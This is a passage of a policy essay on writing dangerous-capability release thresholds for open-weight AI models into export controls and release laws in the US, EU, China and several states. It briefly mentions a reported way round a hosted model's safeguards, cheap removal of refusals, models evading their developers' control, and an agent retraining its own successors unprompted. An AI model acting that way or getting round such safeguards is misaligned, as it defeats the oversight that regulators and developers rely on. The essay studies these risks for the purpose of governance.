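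The regulator can estimate the shortfall by giving a second team more time and a larger budget on the same weights. The margin should cover only what the main test left out. If the testers have already fine-tuned the model and tried several scaffolds, adding the full benefit of those methods again would make the margin too large. Likewise, the margin need not cover test error if the rule already compares the upper bound of the score with the cut-off.

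Later gains are the hardest part to estimate. GLM-5.3 is one data point. Z.ai raised its ExploitBench score by 30 points through post-training alone, about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Most attackers have far fewer resources than Z.ai, so they would probably gain less in the same period, but they have much longer than two months to work on a model.

A gain in percentage points also can't be applied unchanged to other scores, since adding 30 points to a score of 80% would give 110%. Comparing odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, works better. UK AISI and CAISI use a scale based on odds, on which a 400-point gain means a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. If the ExploitBench scores are treated as success rates, GLM-5.3's odds were 3.7 times GLM-5.2's, and the same improvement would take a model from 80% to about 94%. With a danger level of 70%, allowing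 only for a 3.7-fold gain in odds would put the cut-off at about 39%.

The regulator must also choose how far ahead to count gains. The period should extend at least until defenders can realistically have put protection in place, which may take years for hospital equipment and much less for a web browser. The regulator should not limit it to a few months on the assumption that a better open-weight model will soon replace this one, because a threshold that works will hold back some of those replacements, and people will keep improving the old weights.

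A 34-point margin will block some models that nobody would have made dangerous. A regulator who thinks it blocks too many can accept less than 95% protection or pay for better evidence, but should say so openly rather than assume smaller gains.

### Review dates and expiry

The evidence behind a cut-off changes quickly enough to justify a review at least every six months. At the lag AISI measured, an ability that appears in a closed model today may be in a downloadable one by the next review. Each review should also update the frozen baseline, add up what releases have contributed since the previous review, and check whether defences have improved.

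Some events should bring the review forward. Commey lists new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards, and a failure to put promised protections in place. A sudden jump in the capabilities of closed frontier models, like the GPT-6 results on Zero Energy, should also count, because open-weight models may be next.

The cut-off should stay in force until the regulator replaces it. If it lapsed automatically, a missed deadline could lead to the irreversible release of a dangerous model. A refusal to release a particular model should expire unless the regulator renews it, because the model may add little risk once equivalent models are public. Permission to release should also expire if the developer hasn't used it within a few months, because scaffolds will have improved by then.

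Permission should also lapse if the developer changes the model before publishing it. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. GLM-5.3 shows why changes to post-training call for retesting.

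## Writing the threshold into export controls

A release threshold is difficult to write into US export controls because they mostly stop applying to technology once someone publishes it, and publication is what the threshold is meant to govern. Export control law may still seem a natural place for a threshold because it already uses technical measurements to decide who needs a licence.

### How US export controls work

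The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Each entry has a code and usually a technical parameter, such as a chip's processing speed. Exporters classify their products by comparing them with the list. If a product matches an entry, the exporter may need a licence, depending on where the product is going and who will use it. BIS often announces a policy for reviewing applications, such as a "presumption of denial".

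"Export" covers more than shipping goods. Emailing a controlled file abroad is an export, and so is releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A company in California may need a licence before showing a controlled design to an employee on a work visa.

Export controls mostly don't apply to technology and software that count as "published", meaning that anyone can get them and pass them on freely. Scientists can therefore publish papers, and programmers can post code, without asking permission.

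BIS can also act without changing the list, by telling a single company in an "is-informed letter" that certain transactions now need a licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) added export-control entry 4E091, which covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The bureau used training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available.

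Most licence applications faced a presumption of denial, because a single diverted copy could spread worldwide. An exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories, if they met security conditions and kept the weights out of China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also applied to weights that foreign developers produced with chips subject to US controls. It put no new restrictions on hosted access.

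The rule explained how to count operations. For a simple network, the total is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 40 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the trigger. For distillation, if more than 10% of the operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, those spent training it.

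BIS exempted published weights from the licence requirement. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, thought the best open-weight models were weaker than the best closed ones, and judged that "for now" the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. Oddly, this meant that a developer with a model trained using 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to send the weights to a single company in Brazil, and would probably have been refused, but could have posted them on Hugging Face for anyone to download without one.

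People could also fine-tune a published model, up to a limit, without bringing it under the control. The rule's explanatory text put that limit at 2 × 10²⁵ extra operations, but the legal text put it at 2.5 × 10²⁵. Both texts raised the limit to 25% of a reference figure if that was higher. A developer who had used 2.2 × 10²⁵ extra operations could therefore have needed a licence according to the explanatory text but not the legal text.

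Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, since no one would have reason to steal them. The rule set the cutoff at the number of operations needed, using the best published methods, to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. If that number was 2 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would have been exempt. Each stronger open release could have raised the cutoff and exempted more closed models.

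This exemption brought a loose capability comparison into an export rule. It relied on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" without naming them. It also compared operations, so a closed model could have qualified even if its developer's secret methods had made it more capable than the best open model. General benchmarks can also miss a jump in one dangerous skill, like the increase in hacking ability between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

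### What became of the rule

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule. The head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the text stayed in the regulations, and companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance, as the law firm Pillsbury describes. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the press release itself counted as a rule.

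In February 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the White House a final rule that would have rescinded parts of the framework, then withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally ended the framework on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removes entry 4E091. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but the removal is already in force. A drafter who wants to control weights would have to write a new entry.

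### The Mythos and Fable case

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

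Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

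The law firm found both uses novel. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The military-intelligence provision applies to particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

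On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed blocked. The same day, another developer said it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the withdrawal letter relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on model releases. Commerce kept the right to bring the requirement back.

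### What evidence prompted the letter

Anthropic later said the export controls were triggered by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (summarised in MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Baran adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns.

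The seriousness of the finding is disputed. Press reports cited by Mayer Brown describe a method that gave access to the model's full hacking ability, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic says the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but the government has not published a technical case that would allow its account to be checked.

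No published test threshold was involved. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and the withdrawal depended on promises and a new assessment of diversion risk. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but no rule attached legal consequences to the results. Anthropic could not have known beforehand which result would lead to a block, and it had no score to lower afterwards. In the same statement, the company said it supports a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

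The case is a poor template for regulating open weights. The evidence concerned a way to bypass safeguards, and anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so the same standard would block every capable open release. The letter also worked only because Anthropic ran the models on its own computers and could turn them off that evening.

### What an evaluation-based entry would have to say

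Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route. Once BIS has identified the technical parameters that concern it, it could publish a control in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items it wants to control before it has a permanent entry for them. Entries in the series lapse after a year unless BIS extends them. This suits a threshold that needs frequent review, but officials would have to renew the entry on time.

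The parameters themselves would be unlike anything now on the list.

| Item | Parameter | How the exporter finds the value |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | "Total processing performance" of 4,800 or more, or a lower figure for dense chips | Calculates it from the chip's specifications |
| Encryption products | For common methods, a key longer than 56 bits | Reads it from the design |
| Model weights under 4E091 (removed) | 10²⁶ training operations | Adds up the training runs |
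| Model weights under an evaluation-based entry | A score on a named test | Modifies the model and tests it |

Unlike a chip's processing performance, which any two engineers will calculate to be the same, a model's test score may differ between teams because it depends on the fine-tuning, the scaffold, the token budget and the success criterion. The entry would therefore have to name a specific version of a test protocol that fixes all four. BIS would also have to amend the entry when the protocol changed, because a reference to "the current version" would let whoever maintained the protocol change the law without notice.

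The entry should cover models that would score 36% or more under the protocol, whether or not anyone has tested them. If it covered only models that "have scored" that high, a developer could avoid it by never running the test. To spare small developers the testing, the entry could exclude models below a simple cutoff, such as a compute figure or a general benchmark score. Every model above the cutoff would need a test result before publication.

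The entry would also need to cover altered copies. The Diffusion Rule treated foreign-made weights as still controlled after fine-tuning or compression, and a new entry could extend that to all listed weights. Otherwise a developer could publish a slightly retrained version and claim that it was not listed. If a model began below the threshold and crossed it through someone else's fine-tuning, it should count as a new model, and whoever fine-tuned it should be responsible for it.

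An exemption for models that add nothing to what is already public would still make sense, but it should rest on a comparison of scores on the dangerous capability itself, under the same protocol. It also needs the frozen baseline described earlier.

### How a developer would classify its own model

Self-classification is normal in export control. Makers of many encryption products do it, and the Diffusion Rule let developers do it if they thought their closed model was weaker than the best open one. They could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Energy Department. They could also ask BIS to classify the model.

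The same arrangement could work before an open release. If a model fell below the screen, its developer would record that and publish the model. Otherwise, the developer would run the protocol. If the result was far below the cut-off, the developer would classify the model as uncontrolled and keep the transcripts. If it was close to the cut-off, the developer would have to send BIS a classification request and make the weights available for an independent test. A model above the cut-off would need a licence.

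Developers need the test tasks to self-classify their models, but if BIS published the tasks, they would soon end up in training data and the scores would be unreliable. BIS could publish a practice set and keep a second set secret for official tests. It would have to set a lower cut-off for the practice set, because a developer might get a low score on it by chance or through lack of effort.

The official timetable is also a problem. BIS's regulations give it 14 days to answer a classification request and normally 90 days to resolve a licence application, but adversarial fine-tuning and several hundred trials could take months. The developer would have to do most of the testing before applying, and BIS would need staff who could check the results or a laboratory that could repeat the tests.

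Penalties may not deter developers much either. The 2018 act caps civil penalties at $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A free download has no price, so the $300,000 cap would apply, and a large developer could easily afford that unless each download counted as a separate violation. Wilful violations are crimes, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the developer knew the model needed a licence, which is hard when two teams testing in good faith can disagree about the model's score.

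### Narrowing the publication exclusion

None of this would bind an open-weight developer as long as publishing weights exempts them from the controls. BIS would have to change the definition of "published" so that weights above the threshold stay controlled until it authorises their release.

Encryption controls provide a precedent. The control list states that BIS controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than any informational value, and treats it differently from other software. The same argument applies well to a model that can break into computers, because people download it for what it does.

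A narrower change would be easier to defend. It should apply only to the first publication of a model's weights, and not to papers, training code or evaluation results. If it also covered later copies, anyone who shared a model that someone else had released would be exporting illegally, even though the model was already widely available. Once BIS had licensed a release, the weights should count as permanently published, so that users could build on them without legal risk.

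An export rule would cover an ordinary open release, even without a physical shipment, because people abroad can download the files. It is less suited to cases where a developer shares weights only with American companies. To cover those cases, lawmakers would need a domestic approval law.

### Which chokepoints work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can reduce these risks only at the right chokepoints. That principle favours controlling first publication, when one company holds the weights. Controls on later copying would fail because anyone can copy the weights in private.

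Export controls can also target chips, and the November 2026 rule tightens the controls on them. It requires a licence for advanced chips destined for a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This may delay dangerous open-weight models from foreign developers, whom a US release rule would struggle to reach. It does little to limit what people do with a model once it is public, because modifying and running a model takes far fewer chips than developing one.

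Hosted access is another point of control, as the Anthropic letter showed. If other developers use a closed model's outputs to help train an open-weight model, limiting access to the closed model may delay the open-weight one. But such limits affect every customer, and BIS's power to impose them is in doubt.

### The free-speech problem

A licence requirement for publication is what American lawyers call a prior restraint, which means the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech, but it is uncertain whether they would treat model weights as speech.

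The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. It held that source code can be expression, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that the licensing scheme gave officials too much discretion with too few procedural protections. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first, so the decision never became binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but said that judges should also weigh what the code does. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial court upheld a restriction on exporting a disk of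 encryption code, although the government had let the same code go abroad in a printed book.

Publishers would find it harder to claim free-speech protection for weights than for source code, because nobody can read billions of weights and learn an idea from them as a programmer can from code. Weights are more like the machine-readable form of a program, on which the *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion. But researchers do study weights to find out how models work, and a developer might argue that its choices about how a model should answer are a form of expression.

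In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that the status of weights is unclear but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to settle the question. This is sensible, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system the first time a license is refused, and the developer could then publish the weights.

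The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it wants to stop the film, it must go to court and carry the burden of proof, and the court must rule promptly. Courts have required less of licensing schemes that don't depend on a work's content, and the government would surely argue that a scheme based on a hacking test is one of those.

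The Anthropic letter fell well short of the *Freedman* standard. It set no deadline for a decision and gave no detailed reasons, and the company had to comply before any court reviewed it. The 2018 act makes this harder to fix because it exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on court review of agency decisions. Congress would probably have to create a separate right to appeal export decisions about model weights.

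A published test threshold would help with the complaint about discretion in *Bernstein*. An official who must apply a stated score has less room to favour one company or punish another, and a judge can check whether the model reached that score. To check this, the judge and the developer's experts would need to see the secret tasks and the transcripts, under a confidentiality order if necessary.

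The burden of proof is difficult to assign. There is good reason to make developers show that a dangerous capability is absent before they release weights, but *Freedman* places the burden on the government. A drafter could divide it by requiring the developer to run the protocol and submit the results before publishing, much as a company must file safety data. If BIS then refused a licence, the agency would have to go to court within a fixed period, say 30 days, and prove that the model's score, with the stated margin, was above the cut-off. If the developer had tested too little to produce a usable score, the application would be incomplete.

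## Writing the threshold into release law

A domestic release law can control publication directly, whether or not the files leave the country. The EU, California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful AI models, but none sets a dangerous-capability score. They mainly use training compute to define which models they cover, then let each developer decide which test result would be too dangerous.

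### The EU

The EU AI Act comes closest to giving a test result legal force. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and to smaller models that the European Commission designates as posing systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that EU law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

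Article 53 excuses providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of such a model therefore has the same testing duties as one that sells hosted access.

The Act doesn't set a test score above which a model counts as dangerous, although its introductory text lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible systemic risks. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can follow to show compliance, is more detailed. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks. For each, they normally set measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier it hasn't reached. They must allow a safety margin, and may release the model only if they judge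 the risks acceptable.

A test result can have legal consequences in the EU, but the developer chooses the limit that triggers them. Suppose two companies each have a model that succeeds in 55% of replication trials. If one company set its limit at 50% and the other at 80%, only the first would have to hold its model back, unless the Commission rejected the 80% limit as too lax.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can test a model itself, fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall can't retrieve published weights, so the Commission would have to act before publication. It may have time, because a provider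 must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations, though the provider doesn't have to wait for permission to publish.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the developer of such a model has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities. The law covers open weights because it defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and "copying".

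No California official can block a release under SB 53. But if a company's framework promises not to publish the weights of a model that scores above a certain level on a test, publishing them anyway is illegal and carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that never made this promise can publish the weights whatever the model scores.

A company can also change its promise, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons. It could raise a threshold on 1 March, release the weights on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. It would have to summarise its risk assessments by the day of release, but by then nobody could stop the release.

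California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; an autonomous cyberattack or serious crime; or a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". New York's definition is identical, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), and Illinois uses much the same wording.

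That last phrase suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. A developer can't control a downloaded copy, so in a sense every copy has already evaded its developer. It makes more sense to ask whether the model evades its user. A worm that a criminal launches does what its user wants, so it would have to count as an autonomous cyberattack instead. An agent that retrains its own successors without instructions, as in Irregular's experiment, would fit the phrase. The laws don't name a test for either case.

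The $1 billion figure is also hard to convert into a test score. If each break-in caused $50,000 of damage (an invented figure), a worm would need 20,000 victims to reach $1 billion. Starting from one machine, the number of infected machines would have to double a little over 14 times. Whether that happens depends on the supply of vulnerable machines as well as on the model. A court would also have to decide whether 20,000 break-ins count as a single incident.

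New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The final version follows California's approach instead and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework. The law firm Akerman points out that the audit doesn't let the state judge which models are good or bad. The Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

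Dangerous open-weight models may fall below the compute triggers. gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at that precision training can't have used much more than 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU's trigger and about a thirteenth of California's. OpenAI tested what malicious retraining could make the model do before releasing it, but none of these laws would clearly have required that test.

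### Proposals in Congress

Congress hasn't passed a law on releasing frontier models. CSIS reports that an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to a model before release. The review that followed in August reportedly leaves out open-weight models, for which a check before release matters most. CAISI and AISI published an assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but they had no power to delay the release.

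Three bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own proposal, which Politico published in October.

| Proposal | Who evaluates the model | What can stop a release |
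|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval, which every advanced model needs |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A government order |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | A decision by the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal court order that Commerce requests |

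SAFE offers the clearest place for a release threshold because it would require models to meet government safety standards, which could include a capability score. MONITOR could give a score the same force if the regulator made approval depend on it. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. SAFE's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, by then anyone could download a model as capable as the closed models of a year from now.

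The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers open weights without setting a threshold for releasing them. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that version, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July version counts "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can require a new risk assessment, so a company that already sold hosted access would have to report on the risks again when it published the weights. But the company would choose its own risk thresholds and decide for itself whether to publish. For the largest companies, an independent organisation would judge whether precautions were good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, though two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same test scores.

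Other details of the July text would have weakened it for open-weight models. The official in charge could raise the compute trigger by regulation but not lower it, so a small model that became dangerous through better training would stay outside the law. The bill also counted help with a weapon only if the help was "not publicly available". Once one open-weight model could give such help, the next developer could argue that its model added nothing. A frozen baseline would rule out that argument.

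The July bill relied on emergency orders to stop a dangerous release. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", and for 90 days at a time after a full finding. The developer could request a quick hearing, where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the order.

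Imminence is a poor standard for open weights because the harm may come a year after publication, when scaffolds have improved and someone has retrained the model. A judge could reasonably find that such harm isn't imminent on the day before release, the last day an order would work. The SAFE sponsors' outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), likewise describes the bill's emergency power as one for "serious and immediate danger". A better standard for publication would be whether serious harm is foreseeable within a stated period, such as two years.

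Anthropic's draft also requires the risk to be imminent. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the trigger as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

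Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked. Requiring a court order is defensible, since free-speech law may demand one anyway. The larger problem for a release threshold is that Commerce could never set a standard for what counts as safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised revisions.

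Some other proposals avoid a threshold too. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the three state laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models in September. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, but courts usually decide what was reasonable after someone has suffered harm, which is too late to stop a release.

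### China and other developers abroad

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's rules could matter more than American or European ones. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Organisations that develop models without offering the mainland public a service are exempt, so the measures regulate hosted access more than the publication of weights.

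Unlike the EU and the US, China has linked numerical test results to public release. Under TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, providers must test a model on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

These tests mostly concern forbidden content, including political content. They are a poor template for open-weight release rules because they measure refusals, which a user can remove for tens of dollars. But they show that a government can make release depend on stated scores. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai goes further than these tests on dangerous capabilities, although it is voluntary.

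Western laws have limited power over foreign developers. The EU requires a provider based elsewhere to appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a systemic-risk model on the market there, even if the model is open source. A company with European customers has good reason to comply, but one that only posts free files loses little by ignoring the rule. A government could forbid its hospitals and banks from using an uncleared foreign model, but the ban would not stop criminals from using it.

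The more useful response is to test foreign models quickly, warn defenders, and negotiate a common test. China, the EU and the US could agree on a test protocol even if each kept its own cut-off. A developer would then need to produce only one set of results, and a government that chose a higher cut-off would have to defend it in public.

### Who should set the number

A legislature can put the threshold in the statute, tell a regulator to set it, or require each developer to set its own and keep to it.

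A threshold is slowest to change when it is written into a statute. SB 53 took nearly nine months from introduction to signature. The leading score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in less time, so a statutory cut-off could be out of date before it took effect. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, made this objection in a statement published in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the California law for the same inflexibility. A state department will recommend updates every year, but only on which models and developers the law covers, and the updates take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

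A regulator can change thresholds faster if the statute lets it. The July version of FRONTIER would have delayed any change in its coverage thresholds until at least 180 days after publication, about three times as long as Z.ai took to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. A regulator therefore needs the power to change a threshold immediately and take comments afterwards, as BIS did with its November rule on chips. Developers can change their own thresholds overnight, but they can also use that freedom to loosen them.

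A threshold set in statute provides the most certainty, because developers can read it before they begin training and a court can check whether a model exceeded it. A regulator's threshold is nearly as certain if the regulator publishes it well before it applies. Congress should explicitly give the regulator the power to set one, because since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A developer's own threshold may be known only to the developer. OpenAI didn't share its biology thresholds even with METR, and SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security.

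Developers can game all three, but in different ways. If the statute names a fixed test, they can learn how to score just below the cut-off without making the model much safer. A regulator can replace the tasks and keep some secret, though companies will lobby it. A developer that sets its own threshold can instead choose a high number or drop a capability from its list, as Anthropic did with replication. A law that relies on company thresholds provides no way to overrule a bad choice.

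The statute should name the dangerous capabilities, require a test before a model's weights are published, and state what happens if the result is above the threshold. The regulator should set the test protocol and the threshold. The statute also needs a temporary threshold that applies until the regulator sets one, in case the regulator misses its deadline. Developers could still set their own thresholds, but only stricter ones.

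### Who answers for a modified model

Existing laws don't cover most people who modify a model. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used more than 10²⁶ operations of computing power, so someone who downloads a model and retrains it with little compute has no duties under the law. European Commission guidance treats a modifier as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, a third would be 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Almost anyone who removed the model's refusals would use far less.

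SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down dangerous models and their derivatives. CSIS finds that none of the newer state bills it compared kept this provision. The requirement covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it wouldn't have applied to copies on other people's machines.

A fairer rule would assign responsibility using the attacker budget from the release test. If people with that budget could push the model over the cut-off, the original developer shouldn't have published it, and should be liable if it hid or botched the tests. If a modification took far more effort than the budget allowed for, whoever made it should be responsible. The biology start-up METR described, which heavily retrains a model and publishes the new weights, would have to test its version before publishing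 it. A small business that adapts a model for customer service wouldn't have to, unless it trained on dangerous material or used a lot of computing power.

According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability needs a limit for open-weight models, because otherwise a developer could owe damages for a version that a stranger retrained years later, and no insurer could estimate the cost.

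### Hosting sites and cloud providers

A law could require large hosting sites to check that a model has clearance before they list its weights. This would be a simple paperwork check, and it would also cover foreign developers that use American or European sites. Hosts can recognise exact copies of a blocked model by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, but retraining changes the fingerprint, so a modified copy is harder to detect. A US law would also have to address Section 230, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, though courts might not treat weights as ordinary user content.

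Hosts are most useful for enforcing a threshold before a model is first released. Requiring them to delete every later copy would burden them heavily and mainly stop casual users.

Cloud providers can help prevent misuse of the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, running them all year would cost about $1.1 million, so many users would rent them for short periods, and the provider could check who they were. SB 1047 would have placed duties on compute providers, but SB 53 and RAISE apply only to developers. Identity checks are much less effective for small models, which people can run on their own machines and a worm can run on hijacked ones. A provider also can't easily tell an attack from ordinary work without looking at its customers' private data.

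### Objections to release thresholds

Some opponents make a good argument that licensing would end open-weight releases even if the law never banned them. A company with a hosted model can win approval by promising to monitor users and close accounts, but an open-weight developer can't promise either. Officials also have an incentive to refuse, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would hardly notice a useful model that never appeared. Testing could also be expensive. The $2 million retraining budget suggested earlier is nearly half the estimated $4.2 million cost of training gpt-oss-120b.

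Publishing a numerical cut-off would address part of this objection, because an official would have to approve any model that scored below it. A standard such as "unacceptably dangerous" would give a cautious official much more room to refuse. Cheap screening would spare most developers the full test, and the government could pay to test models from universities and small companies. None of this helps if the cut-off is so low that every useful model exceeds it. Before a rule takes effect, the regulator should therefore run the test on existing open-weight models and publish how many the rule would have blocked.

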